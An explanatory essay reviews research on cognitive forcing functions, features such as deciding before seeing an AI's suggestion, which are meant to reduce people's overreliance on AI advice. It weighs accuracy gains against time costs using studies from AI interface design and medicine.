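# The productivity cost of cognitive forcing functions in AI-assisted work

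## What cognitive forcing functions are and why they conflict with delegation

A cognitive forcing function is a feature, applied at the moment of decision, that makes a person reason about a case before going on. For example, in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) built an interface for choosing healthier meals with an AI's help. It shows a photograph of a plate of food, and the person has to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and swap it for something that tastes similar and has fewer. The interface holds back the AI's suggestion until the person has chosen an ingredient and a replacement. It then shows the suggestion with an explanation, and the person can keep or change their answer. This decide-first design was one of several they built to stop people from accepting an AI's mistakes.

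A cognitive forcing function deliberately slows the person down. People often turn to an AI to save time, so a designer who adds one gives up some of that saving in the hope of fewer errors.

Delegation here means handing a task or decision to an AI so that a person spends less time on it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, use a stricter definition that also includes assigning authority and responsibility, so that someone remains accountable for the outcome. That is why a person usually checks a delegated task in some way.

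A person deciding whether to accept an AI's suggestion can make two kinds of mistake, which *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) sets out in a simple diagram. Overreliance is accepting a wrong suggestion, and researchers measure it as the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. Underreliance is rejecting a correct one. A person who rejects every suggestion has no overreliance but also gets no benefit from the AI.

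Friction is any deliberate addition of time, effort or steps to an interaction. Every cognitive forcing function is a form of friction, but plenty of friction doesn't force people to think. A person can sit through a delay or click through a confirmation box while thinking about something else. Buçinca and colleagues also tried a thirty-second wait before the suggestion appeared. They counted it as a forcing function because they expected people to form a guess in the meantime, though people may not actually do so.

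Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, have some evidence that many don't. Their participants wrote a short essay on the four-day working week with a chatbot that at first would coach them but would not write for them. For one group, the writing feature unlocked once the draft contained a position and an argument for it. For another, it unlocked on a timer copied from a participant whose draft had earned it, whatever their own draft looked like. Sixty people in the timer group got the feature before they handed in their essays. When it arrived, 38 of them had not yet written down a position and a supporting argument, and 16 of those had an empty page. (Some may have been thinking without typing, so 38 is probably too high a count of people who merely waited.)

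Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction on theoretical grounds in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*. A slow system or a cluttered screen uses up working memory without helping with the task. They want friction that directs the user's effort to the task itself, for instance by presenting a structured disagreement between several AI agents for the user to settle.

### From the emergency department to the AI interface

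The idea comes from medicine, where the suggestion a doctor accepts too quickly is often the doctor's own. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, Pat Croskerry (2003) argued that thinking errors underlie most diagnostic errors in emergency departments, and that doctors can learn to prevent them through metacognition, or watching their own reasoning. Doctors learn which kinds of situations tend to mislead them and, when they recognise one, apply a rule that forces them to take a second look. Croskerry described universal, generic and specific strategies, with the specific ones aimed at known pitfalls in clinical reasoning.

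Some cognitive forcing functions are checklists. The randomised trial *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* gave students and doctors the mnemonic SLOW, in which each letter stands for a prompt against particular biases. "Sure?" targets overconfidence, "Opposite" targets anchoring (sticking to one's first idea), and "Worst case scenario" targets the habit of ending a search as soon as one finds something.

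A diagnostic time-out is a pause to ask whether the diagnosis is right. *Delayed diagnosis of selected thoracic and mediastinal conditions in young adults*, a clinical review, recommends one when a patient treated for asthma fails to improve, so that the doctor asks whether the patient has asthma instead of which drug to add. An event triggers the time-out, not the passing of time alone, so the clinical version already distinguished thinking from waiting.

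*Cognitive debiasing 2* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes forcing functions that range from absolute constraints, through "if this, then this" rules, to gentle nudges. Its example of an absolute constraint is removing concentrated potassium solutions from hospital wards. With the solutions gone, staff don't have to think harder to avoid misusing them. A *cognitive* forcing function, as the paper describes it, instead depends on the clinician consciously stepping back and considering alternatives.

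In medicine, teaching people to use cognitive forcing has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained in debiasing made fewer diagnostic errors on written cases of paediatric bipolar disorder. It also describes a study by Sherbino in which training in forcing strategies did not reduce medical students' errors on computer-based cases. Buçinca and colleagues distinguish such training, which is meant to improve later decisions, from interventions at the moment of decision, and cite clinical studies in which these interventions improved accuracy more than training did. They applied interventions of this second kind to AI.

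In medicine, forcing functions guard against a doctor's own hunches, which come unprompted, but in AI-assisted work they guard against suggestions that are fluent and often come with reasons. Because designers control when these suggestions appear, they can easily make people decide before seeing them. It is harder to choose how much friction to add. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) calls this trade-off a central challenge in designing forcing functions: too little friction prompts no thought, and too much can overload people, worsen their work or put them off the AI.

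### Two accounts of why people accept wrong suggestions

Which feature a designer should reach for depends on why people accept wrong suggestions in the first place, and researchers have two main explanations.

One argument for cognitive forcing functions rests on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind that uses rules of thumb (System 1) and a slow, effortful, analytical kind (System 2). Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely analyse each suggestion and instead follow their general impression of how good the AI is. Even an explanation can add to that impression, because people may take its presence as a sign of competence without reading it closely. On this view, the remedy is to interrupt the automatic response so that analysis has a chance to start. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the same theory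 to approval prompts, which ask a person to allow an AI agent's next action before it runs.

Croskerry and colleagues write that the vast majority of daily decisions rely on fast thinking and that we could not live without it. Nobody in this literature thinks it is simply bad. Researchers in medical education still dispute whether intuition causes most diagnostic errors, and some psychologists criticize the two-system division in general.

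Vasconcelos and colleagues offer the other explanation. In their cost-benefit account, people choose between engaging with a task and relying on the AI by weighing the effort and benefit of each, perhaps without noticing. If checking an answer takes about as much work as producing one, many people will skip the check. For example, reading the AI's written explanation of its answer to a reading-comprehension question can take as much effort as reading the passage. People rely on the AI less when the stakes are obvious, and they rarely send a suggested auto-reply to an important email from their boss.

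A designer can therefore remedy this by making checking easier or making a right answer worth more, and the paper's own maze experiments gave results consistent with both. The paper fits forcing functions into the same scheme, as devices that make it harder to rely on the AI.

The two explanations lead to different designs. Suppose an analyst gets an AI draft full of figures from company filings and tends to accept it without checking. A designer who believes the dual-process explanation adds a question before the "accept" button, asking which figures the analyst doubts most and why. A designer who believes the cost-benefit explanation links each figure to its source line in the filing. The links may go unclicked if the analyst accepts drafts automatically and never considers checking. But if the problem is the effort of checking, the analyst may give the question a token answer, because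 making something up is still easier than opening three filings.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people reasoning puzzles and let them consult a chatbot that was set up to get some of them wrong. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When people in this group consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without the bonuses or feedback.

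That seems to support the cost-benefit account, since behaviour changed when the rewards did. But people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and the experiment combined money with feedback, so it cannot show which of them caused the change. Shaw and Nave interpret the result in dual-process terms, as rewards and feedback re-engaging System 2. The two accounts may be partly compatible. Accepting answers automatically could be a habit that people form after many checks that find no errors, in which case a designer might need to both interrupt the habit and make checking easier.

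### What forcing takes back from delegation

A checklist adds a little time to thinking that a doctor was already doing. With AI, the user often hoped to skip the thinking. Delegation saves time largely by removing human thought from each case, so a forcing function reduces the savings by requiring some of that thought again.

A thought experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) quantifies this. Two analysts each use the same AI model to produce a one-page brief that takes ninety minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures, and finishes after thirty-four minutes. The other thinks the draft looks good and hands it over after six. Measured by time alone, the analyst who skipped the check is fifteen times as fast as someone working by hand, while the careful analyst is less than three times as fast. The careful analyst spent the extra twenty-eight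 minutes checking and correcting the draft, and a forcing function tries to get the hasty analyst to spend that time too.

Lijo also states the limit in general form. Say a task takes *H* minutes by hand. With the AI, a person spends *P* minutes specifying it, *L* minutes waiting and *V* minutes checking. Then the speedup can be at most

*H* / (*P* + *L* + *V*)

however good the AI is. A more accurate model does not raise this ceiling unless people respond by checking less.

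Reviewing AI output can sharply limit the time that delegation saves. OpenAI announced *GDPval* (2025), its test of AI models on tasks from real occupations, by saying that models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. *GDPval* also estimates the speedup when an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. For GPT-5, a 2025 model, that speedup was between 1.12 and 1.39 times. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit it to 3.6 times even if nothing needed redoing. These estimates may understate the AI's advantage a little, because *GDPval* leaves out the time that someone would often spend reviewing a human professional's work.

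A forcing function adds time to the denominator, and the amount depends on how much of the task the person has to redo. Participants in the meal study got through 26 plates in about a quarter of an hour, so answering first cannot have added much time per plate. But under a literal decide-first rule, the analyst would have to write the whole ninety-minute brief before looking at the AI's version, so using the AI would save no time.

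Forcing functions conflict with delegation a little less than task times suggest, because some of the time people save by skipping the thinking is lost later. Often someone else loses it, such as whoever finds the two wrong figures in the hasty analyst's brief and has to deal with them. It can also be the same person. In the essay experiment, Su and colleagues found that people who had to develop an argument before the chatbot would write for them took 4.8 minutes longer over the essay than people with an ordinary chatbot. They then took 4.8 minutes less over a follow-up task, in which everyone judged passages about the same sources without AI. The researchers suggest that the ordinary chatbot's users had partly put off the thinking until they judged the passages. That seems plausible, but someone who hands in the essay and never returns to the subject still saves the 4.8 minutes.

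### Three responses

A designer who believes the conflict is real can accept the slowdown, make checking easier, or have a machine do the checking instead of the person.

Accepting the slowdown means treating human review as part of the job and planning for it. *HAIF* (2026) is a framework of this kind for teams that combine people and AI agents. Teams set aside time to validate AI output, in proportion to how much autonomy the AI has, and record how long reviews take and how often reviewers pass something wrong. People can review work that no automatic test could grade, such as an open-ended report, and a team with review hours in its schedule has less reason to skip them when a deadline comes. However, those hours reduce the time saved by delegation, and they achieve little if reviewers spend them waiting for a button to become active.

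Making checking faster targets *V* directly. Sources next to claims, tests that come with code, and displays of exactly what changed all let a person verify more in the same time. Lijo supports this approach with a simple mathematical model of a worker who knows how often the AI errs and weighs the time spent checking against the harm a missed error would do. In that model, a more accurate AI speeds up the work but doesn't reduce the number of errors that slip through, because the worker checks less. This holds until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. Faster checking, also in the model, does reduce the number of missed errors.

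This is hard to build. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave their participants flawless explanations, which they acknowledge real systems don't provide. If the dual-process account is right, a neat row of citations may also reassure people who never open any of them.

Having a machine do the check would remove the person from most cases, somewhat as removing potassium from the ward did. How far this can go depends on what Tomašev and colleagues call verifiability, meaning how difficult and expensive it is to establish whether a result is right. Software can check a mathematical proof or a formal specification of a program, so someone can delegate such work without having to trust whoever did it. Open-ended research has no such test, so the person delegating it needs either a delegate they already trust or expensive human oversight.

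Another AI can do some of the checking where no formal test exists, but it may skip checks for the same reason people do. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs against company filings. When the reviewer's instructions gave the drafter's true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When they understated that rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs.

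## Measuring the benefit: errors caught and good advice rejected

A forcing function should make people reject more of an AI's wrong suggestions, but anything that makes people warier will also make them reject some correct ones. To measure both effects, experimenters mix known errors with correct suggestions and record how often people accept the errors (overreliance) and how often they reject the correct suggestions (underreliance).

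The rate of errors caught and the rate of good advice rejected can each mislead on their own. Suppose a prompt cuts acceptance of wrong suggestions from 60% to 40%. If acceptance of right suggestions stays at 90%, people have become better at telling good advice from bad. If it drops to 70%, they have only become more suspicious of all advice. In signal detection theory, the first change is a gain in sensitivity and the second is a shift in criterion.

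The experiment also needs a group of people who work without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly. The suggestions clearly swayed the readers, but some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been hard to read anyway. Finding out how many would require a group that read them without AI.

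The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) describes an experiment that compared people with and without AI. Capraro, Marcoccia and Quattrociocchi asked about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and deliberately chose an AI model that usually got these questions wrong. People without the AI answered 27% of the questions correctly, and people with it answered 9% correctly. So some people who would have been right alone asked the AI and ended up wrong.

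Asking people how confident they are is no substitute for these measurements. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when an AI tool suggested it and 40.0% of the time when the tool was wrong. They tended to be more confident with the tool on, but their confidence did not track whether the tool was right.

Deciding what counts as good reliance is also difficult. Many researchers call reliance appropriate when people accept right suggestions and reject wrong ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and distinguishes it from strategy-graded reliance, which concerns whether following the AI was a sensible policy given what the person could know. Someone who can't check an answer can reasonably follow an AI that is right 99 times in 100, but will sometimes accept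 an error, which outcome-graded measures count as overreliance.

### The meal-substitution experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos's meal study remains the standard test of forcing functions for AI advice, and it measured most of what is needed to assess their benefit. The researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who had seen only exploratory designs, which left 199.

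Each person worked through two blocks of thirteen plates, with a different design in each block. The first plate in each block was practice. The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. It was right on 75% of the plates. On the others, it failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which had few. The interface listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so an attentive person could notice that, say, the rice was missing.

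Three designs were forcing functions: the decide-first design, the thirty-second wait, and a button that people had to press to see the suggestion. Two others showed the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and one of these also gave a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In a sixth condition, people worked without AI.

When the AI was wrong, people accepted its choice of ingredient 64% of the time with the explanation designs and 48% of the time with forcing. The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with forcing. The share who rejected the AI's choice but picked another wrong ingredient hardly changed (27% and 26%), so nearly all the extra rejections led to right answers.

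People with no AI found the right ingredient on 49% of the same plates. Bad advice lowered that rate by 41 percentage points among people given explanations, and cognitive forcing reduced that gap by 19 points.

Over all the plates, though, forcing made no significant difference. People with forcing found the right ingredient 57% of the time and people with explanations 56%, both well above the 42% for people without AI. When a correct answer also required the best replacement, forcing raised accuracy from 3% to 9% on plates where the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy was 33% with forcing and 35% without it. Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that forcing would improve overall performance, but reported that their results did not support this.

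Later papers don't always distinguish the two findings. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, for instance, summarises the study as showing that stricter forcing "improved objective decision quality", but that result is for the plates the AI got wrong.

### How often the AI has to be wrong

If forcing helped on wrong suggestions and made almost no difference overall, it probably did some harm on right ones. The published means allow a rough estimate of how much. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the plates,

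overall accuracy = 0.25 × (accuracy when the AI is wrong) + 0.75 × (accuracy when it is right)

The AI was wrong in a quarter of cases. With the explanation designs, people found the right ingredient in 56% of all cases and 8% of those where the AI was wrong, so they found it in about 72% of those where the AI was right (0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 72 = 56). The same calculation gives about 67% for the forcing designs. Forcing therefore raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right.

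Call the gain on wrong suggestions *G*, the loss on right ones *L*, and the AI's error rate *e*. Forcing raises total accuracy when *e* × *G* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *L*, which means when

*e* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

With *G* = 19 and *L* = 5, the break-even error rate is 5/24, or about 21%. If the AI is wrong on 250 of 1,000 plates, forcing would add about 48 right answers and remove about 38. If the AI is wrong on only 50, forcing would add about 10 and remove about 48.

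The same calculation with the study's other measures gives higher thresholds. In each pair of figures in the table, the first is for the explanation designs and the second is for the forcing designs.

| Measure | AI wrong | All plates | AI right (calculated) | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed | 8% → 27% | 56% → 57% | 72% → 67% | 21% |
| Reduction in carbohydrates | 3.0% → 11.4% | 35.7% → 35.2% | 46.6% → 43.1% | 29% |
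| Right ingredient and best replacement | 3% → 9% | 35% → 33% | 46% → 41% | 44% |

These thresholds are imprecise because they are calculated from rounded means, and the overall differences behind them were not statistically significant. If forcing made no difference overall, the threshold would be 25% on every measure, because that was how often the AI erred in the experiment. The overall means for finding the ingredient each have a standard error of about two points, so the true threshold on that measure could be near zero or near 40%.

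The direction of this result is more certain than the exact number. As long as forcing makes people reject some good advice, it helps less as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good advice to reject. Many current models are wrong far less than a fifth of the time on routine work. If people responded as they did to the meal suggestions, forcing them to think about every case would make such work less accurate as well as slower. Forcing could still help overall on long or unfamiliar tasks, where the same models fail more often.

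People may respond differently to a more accurate AI. Overlooking the starchiest food on a plate is a conspicuous mistake, and a better model's remaining errors are likely to be subtler, so forcing might catch a smaller share of them. But people might also give up their own answer more readily when the AI has a good record, so they would reject fewer correct suggestions. The formula also doesn't account for errors that do much more harm than rejecting a good suggestion, which can justify forcing at far lower error rates.

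The experiment does not show how forcing leads people to reject good advice. People who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. It is also possible that some people never press the button for the AI's suggestion, so they miss good advice as well as bad. In that case, the lower overreliance partly reflects using the AI less.

People often rejected good advice even without forcing. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have chosen the right ingredient 75% of the time, compared with the 56% or 57% that people managed. By the same arithmetic as before, nearly half the mistakes with the explanation designs, and more than half with forcing, came on plates where the AI was right. An organisation that tracks only overreliance would not count these mistakes.

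A feature that helps people recognise which suggestions are right could avoid the trade-off by raising *G* without raising *L*. Fok and Weld argue that explanations do this only when they let a person verify the answer. Of the 29 comparisons they list from earlier studies, only five clearly show complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. All five used explanations that allowed verification, such as a path drawn through a maze. Most of the rest explained how the AI had reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it, which gives a reader little evidence of whether the answer is right.

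### Who benefited, and what later experiments found

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that forcing would help some people more than others. They used four questions to measure participants' need for cognition, a stable trait reflecting how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split them at the median score. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the upper half's rate of finding the best swap from 2% to 11%. The lower half's rate went from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. The researchers concluded that forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think, and that it could widen the performance gap between the two groups.

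The evidence for that gap is weaker than it sounds. On the easier measure, finding the right ingredient, forcing raised the success rate from 8% to 29% in the upper half and from 9% to 26% in the lower half, and both increases were significant. The researchers also analysed the two halves separately, and a significant change in only one half does not establish that the halves differ.

With the explanation designs, the half of participants who most enjoy thinking accepted 77% of the AI's wrong ingredient choices, compared with 50% in the lower half, so they were not more sceptical of the AI to begin with. The gap arose partly because people in the lower half more often picked a different wrong ingredient (38% against 16%). Cognitive forcing cut acceptance to 57% in the upper half and 37% in the lower half, but only the upper half's drop was statistically significant.

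Participants in the upper half for need for cognition also trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the explanation designs, while the lower half's ratings hardly differed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that stricter forcing might therefore suit people with a low need for cognition, who may benefit from it and still accept it. They did not test this, and an employer acting on it would have to give staff a personality questionnaire.

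*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports similar differences between people in a larger Beijing Normal University experiment on how sceptical people are of ChatGPT's answers. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025), people with a high need for cognition again benefited more from the AI's explanations.

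De Jong and colleagues tried a different way of forcing thought by showing people only part of the AI's explanation. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. That fits Fok and Weld's argument, at least for the networks, where a person can check a complete explanation of a route link by link. Hiding part of the explanation adds effort and makes the route harder to check.

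Forcing has raised overall accuracy in at least one experiment. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the interface made people pause over the AI's advice only when their trust in it was high. The pauses reduced overreliance and improved people's final decisions. The break-even formula predicts this result if people are especially likely to accept an error when their trust is high. When trust was low, the researchers tried a ten-second "AI is thinking" message to get people to reject good advice less often, but it did not reduce these rejections.

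Reviews have not yet settled whether cognitive forcing helps. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, finds mixed results for interventions in general. It lists cognitive forcing among those with a positive influence, but its table cites only one study for that entry. It also notes that studies often ignore task difficulty, which can considerably change how people use an AI.

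### Trials in medicine

Medical researchers have been testing for longer whether teaching or telling doctors to think harder helps them diagnose better. Several of their trials found no improvement.

In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues gave 145 medical students a 90-minute seminar on two biases: stopping the search after finding one diagnosis, and favouring a diagnosis that comes easily to mind. A control group of 46 was given the same time for private study. In an exam more than three weeks later, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the control group looked for a second diagnosis in cases that had one. In cases where a common diagnosis was tempting but an uncommon one was correct, 45% of each group found the correct diagnosis.

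The exam also tested for the opposite mistake by including cases where the obvious diagnosis was the only one. In these cases, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the controls named a second diagnosis that wasn't there, but the difference was not significant. Students in both groups searched at least as often when there was nothing to find as when there was. Searching more would not have helped them much unless they also got better at knowing when to search.

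This trial could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers assigned students by rotation instead of at random, the groups were of very different sizes, and the study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about 20 percentage points or more. Sherbino and colleagues also point out that novices may already reason slowly and deliberately, in which case a forcing strategy would have no hasty intuition to interrupt. They suggest that experts might benefit more.

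Telling doctors to slow down has done no better. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014) asked one year's residents to diagnose twenty cases as quickly as they could without making mistakes, and the next year's residents to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group spent longer on each case, but accuracy was nearly the same, at 45.0% for the careful group and 44.5% for the quick one. In both groups, residents spent longer on the cases they got wrong, probably because those cases were harder, so time spent is a poor sign of a good decision.

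The two groups came from different years, so they may have differed in other ways. But in *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning*, Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned doctors to instructions to work quickly or slowly, and also found no effect on accuracy. Experience mattered much more. Emergency physicians got 71% of the cases right, compared with 43% for residents, and were quicker.

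More structured methods have failed too. In *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) had 186 students diagnose cases either from first impressions or through a short or long guided reflection, in which they came up with alternative diagnoses and evidence for and against each. Neither version improved accuracy. The randomised trial of the SLOW mnemonic, *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, did not find that it reduced diagnostic errors either.

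Reviews that pool many such studies find a benefit. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) combined 29 experiments with 2,732 participants. After excluding three studies that had trained people with the tool beforehand, the researchers estimated an improvement of 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with a tool would score higher than about 58% of people without one. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, a meta-analysis of studies published from 2000 to 2016, found a larger effect of 0.38 for guided reflection.

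Sceptics of forcing hold that most diagnostic errors come from gaps in knowledge, which reflection cannot fill. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016), a review by Geoffrey Norman and colleagues, concludes that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, while helping them reorganise what they know has small but consistent benefits. Defenders of forcing can answer that neither a seminar weeks earlier nor an instruction to be careful forces anyone to do anything about the case at hand. That is a fair reply to the studies by Sherbino, Norman and Monteiro, but it does not explain Lambe and colleagues' result, because their students had to reflect on each case before settling on a diagnosis.

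The sceptics' point about knowledge also helps to reconcile the clinical trials with the meal study. It may be much easier to restore someone's own judgment than to improve on it. In most of the clinical trials, doctors received no wrong suggestions, so they could improve only by surpassing their usual judgment. In the meal study, the AI's errors had lowered people's performance far below their unaided 49%, and forcing brought it part of the way back, to 27%.

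If so, people's unaided performance puts a rough ceiling on what forcing can achieve, unless the interface also gives them a way to verify the answer. An organisation can estimate that ceiling with little effort before it builds anything, by having its reviewers work alone through cases its AI got wrong, with the AI's answers removed. If the reviewers get most of them right, a forcing function could help them catch the AI's errors. If they get few right, making them think longer about the AI's suggestion will probably not help much, and it would be better to give them sources or tests to check it against.

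## Measuring the cost: time, effort and avoidance

A forcing function takes time on every decision it applies to, including the many where the AI was right. It also takes effort, and people who resent it may stop using the AI or look for a way round the constraint. These costs don't always rise and fall together, so an organisation that measures only one can easily misjudge the total.

### What to count

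Time seems the easiest to measure. A timer can run from the moment a person opens a case until they submit a final answer, including any prompting, waiting, reading and revising. Choosing what to compare that time with is harder. Comparing people who use an AI with a forcing function to people who use the same AI without one shows how much time the forcing function adds. Measuring how much time the AI itself saves also requires a group that works without AI.

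Staff estimates of the time a chatbot saves are a poor substitute for measurement. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, asked 401 people to predict how long short tasks would take, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with a chatbot. The first group expected the chatbot to save 68.5 seconds per task, but people took about as long with it as without it, except on the harder tasks, where it saved 26 seconds. Predictions for working alone were accurate on average, while predictions for working with the chatbot were almost a minute too low. A manager who relied on such estimates would think a forcing function could add over a minute to each task before cancelling out the chatbot's time savings, when those savings were small or absent.

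The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, but it answered in about three seconds, so a faster model would hardly have changed the total times. People spent nearly all their time writing prompts and dealing with the replies. On one logic problem, the replies were so wordy that people with the chatbot took almost two minutes longer than people without it, and a clearer model might have helped there.

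Effort needs its own measure, usually the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a short questionnaire about how demanding, rushed or frustrating a task felt. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot lowered people's scores by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale even though it saved them no time overall. People may delegate partly to avoid effort, and friction can remove that benefit without making the task take longer.

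*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that people often found the designs that cut overreliance most to be frustrating, complex or cumbersome. This matters mainly because it can change how people use the tool. They may abandon it if it is optional, and if it is compulsory they may ignore the AI's suggestions or type just enough to get past the constraint.

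Logs can reveal this behaviour, which satisfaction ratings won't show. Useful data include how often people open the AI's suggestion, how often they revise their first answer after seeing it, and what they type into any required field. The average time should also include cases where people gave up on the tool. Otherwise the friction will seem to cause less delay as the people it slows down most drop out of the data.

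### Deciding first, with and without a timer

Few researchers have looked at accuracy and time together. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) examined both using logic puzzles about sick aliens. Participants saw each alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and had to prescribe the medicine that used the most symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but second-best one 0.5, and a wrong one 0.

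The researchers set the AI to recommend the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. They counted agreement with a second-best or wrong recommendation as overreliance. Some participants had no AI, some saw its recommendation along with the puzzle, some had to answer before seeing it, and others got a random mixture. To create time pressure, the researchers showed a 60-second countdown for each puzzle and, when participants had to answer first, a 20-second countdown for revising their answer. Participants could continue after a countdown ended, but the numbers turned red.

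In experiment 2, 316 people each worked for twenty minutes, either with timers or without. With timers, people who saw the AI's answer first took 41 seconds per puzzle and had an overreliance rate of 59%. People who decided first took 55 seconds and had a rate of 44%. Both differences were significant, but accuracy was about the same, at 0.74 and 0.76. Without timers, the times were 76 and 79 seconds, and the two designs did not differ significantly in time, overreliance or accuracy.

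In experiment 1, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers in every other block. Deciding first was significantly slower in both settings, by 17 seconds in each. The table gives average seconds per puzzle, with accuracy in brackets.

| Experiment and setting | No AI | AI's answer first | Decide-first | Overreliance (AI first → decide-first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no timer | 63 (0.58) | 48 (0.74) | 65 (0.75) | 51% → 37% |
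| 1, timer | 41 (0.59) | 39 (0.72) | 56 (0.75) | 56% → 42% |
| 2, no timer | 86 (0.66) | 76 (0.77) | 79 (0.79) | 41% → 36% |
| 2, timer | 44 (0.51) | 41 (0.74) | 55 (0.76) | 59% → 44% |

The time added by a decide-first rule probably varies because the rule mostly makes people do thinking they would otherwise have skipped. In experiment 2, without timers, people who could see the AI's answer spent 76 seconds on a puzzle, compared with 86 seconds for people working alone. If they were working out most of the answer anyway, having to commit to one first would add little time. With timers, people who saw the answer first took only a little over half as long and accepted more bad recommendations. People who had to decide first could not skip the thinking in this way.

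That could also explain the results from the untimed blocks in experiment 1. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who had worked against a timer kept up the quick pace after it was gone. Some of the "untimed" results therefore came from people who were still hurrying, so the researchers gave each person only one setting in experiment 2.

If a company tests a forcing function in a quiet week, it will probably underestimate how much the function slows people down when the queue is long. It may also underestimate the benefit, since people in a hurry accept more of the AI's mistakes.

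When there is a queue, the slowdown also means fewer finished cases. At the average speeds in experiment 2 with timers, a person would finish about 29 puzzles in twenty minutes when seeing the AI's answer first, 22 when deciding first and 27 without AI. Multiplying by accuracy gives about 22, 17 and 14 points, respectively. By this rough calculation, deciding first reduced the score by about a quarter compared with seeing the AI's answer first, but the score was still higher than without AI. The calculation gives a wrong prescription zero points, but in real medicine it could do a lot of harm.

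### Deciding first among radiologists

Swaroop and colleagues studied online workers solving unfamiliar puzzles. Experts with practised routines may respond differently, and in one study of clinical imaging, deciding before seeing the AI's advice seemed to add no time.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the image, and the other eight recorded their own diagnoses before revealing the assessment. The two groups took about the same time per image, with medians of 139 and 152 seconds and averages of 189 and 191, although the researchers had expected deciding first to be much slower.

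With so few people, this is weak evidence that the order makes no difference. The fastest radiologist averaged just over a minute per image and the slowest more than six. Based on the published standard errors, the difference between the average times for the two orders has a standard error of about 42 seconds. Deciding first could add a minute per image or save one.

Another, less encouraging explanation is that the decide-first group hardly used the AI. They often spent little time looking at its assessments, and they changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing them. When they and the AI disagreed, they kept their original answer about 95% of the time. The AI was right on 94% of findings and they were right on 90%, so some of the advice they didn't follow was probably worth taking. A forcing function can seem to take little time or effort because people are ignoring the AI's advice.

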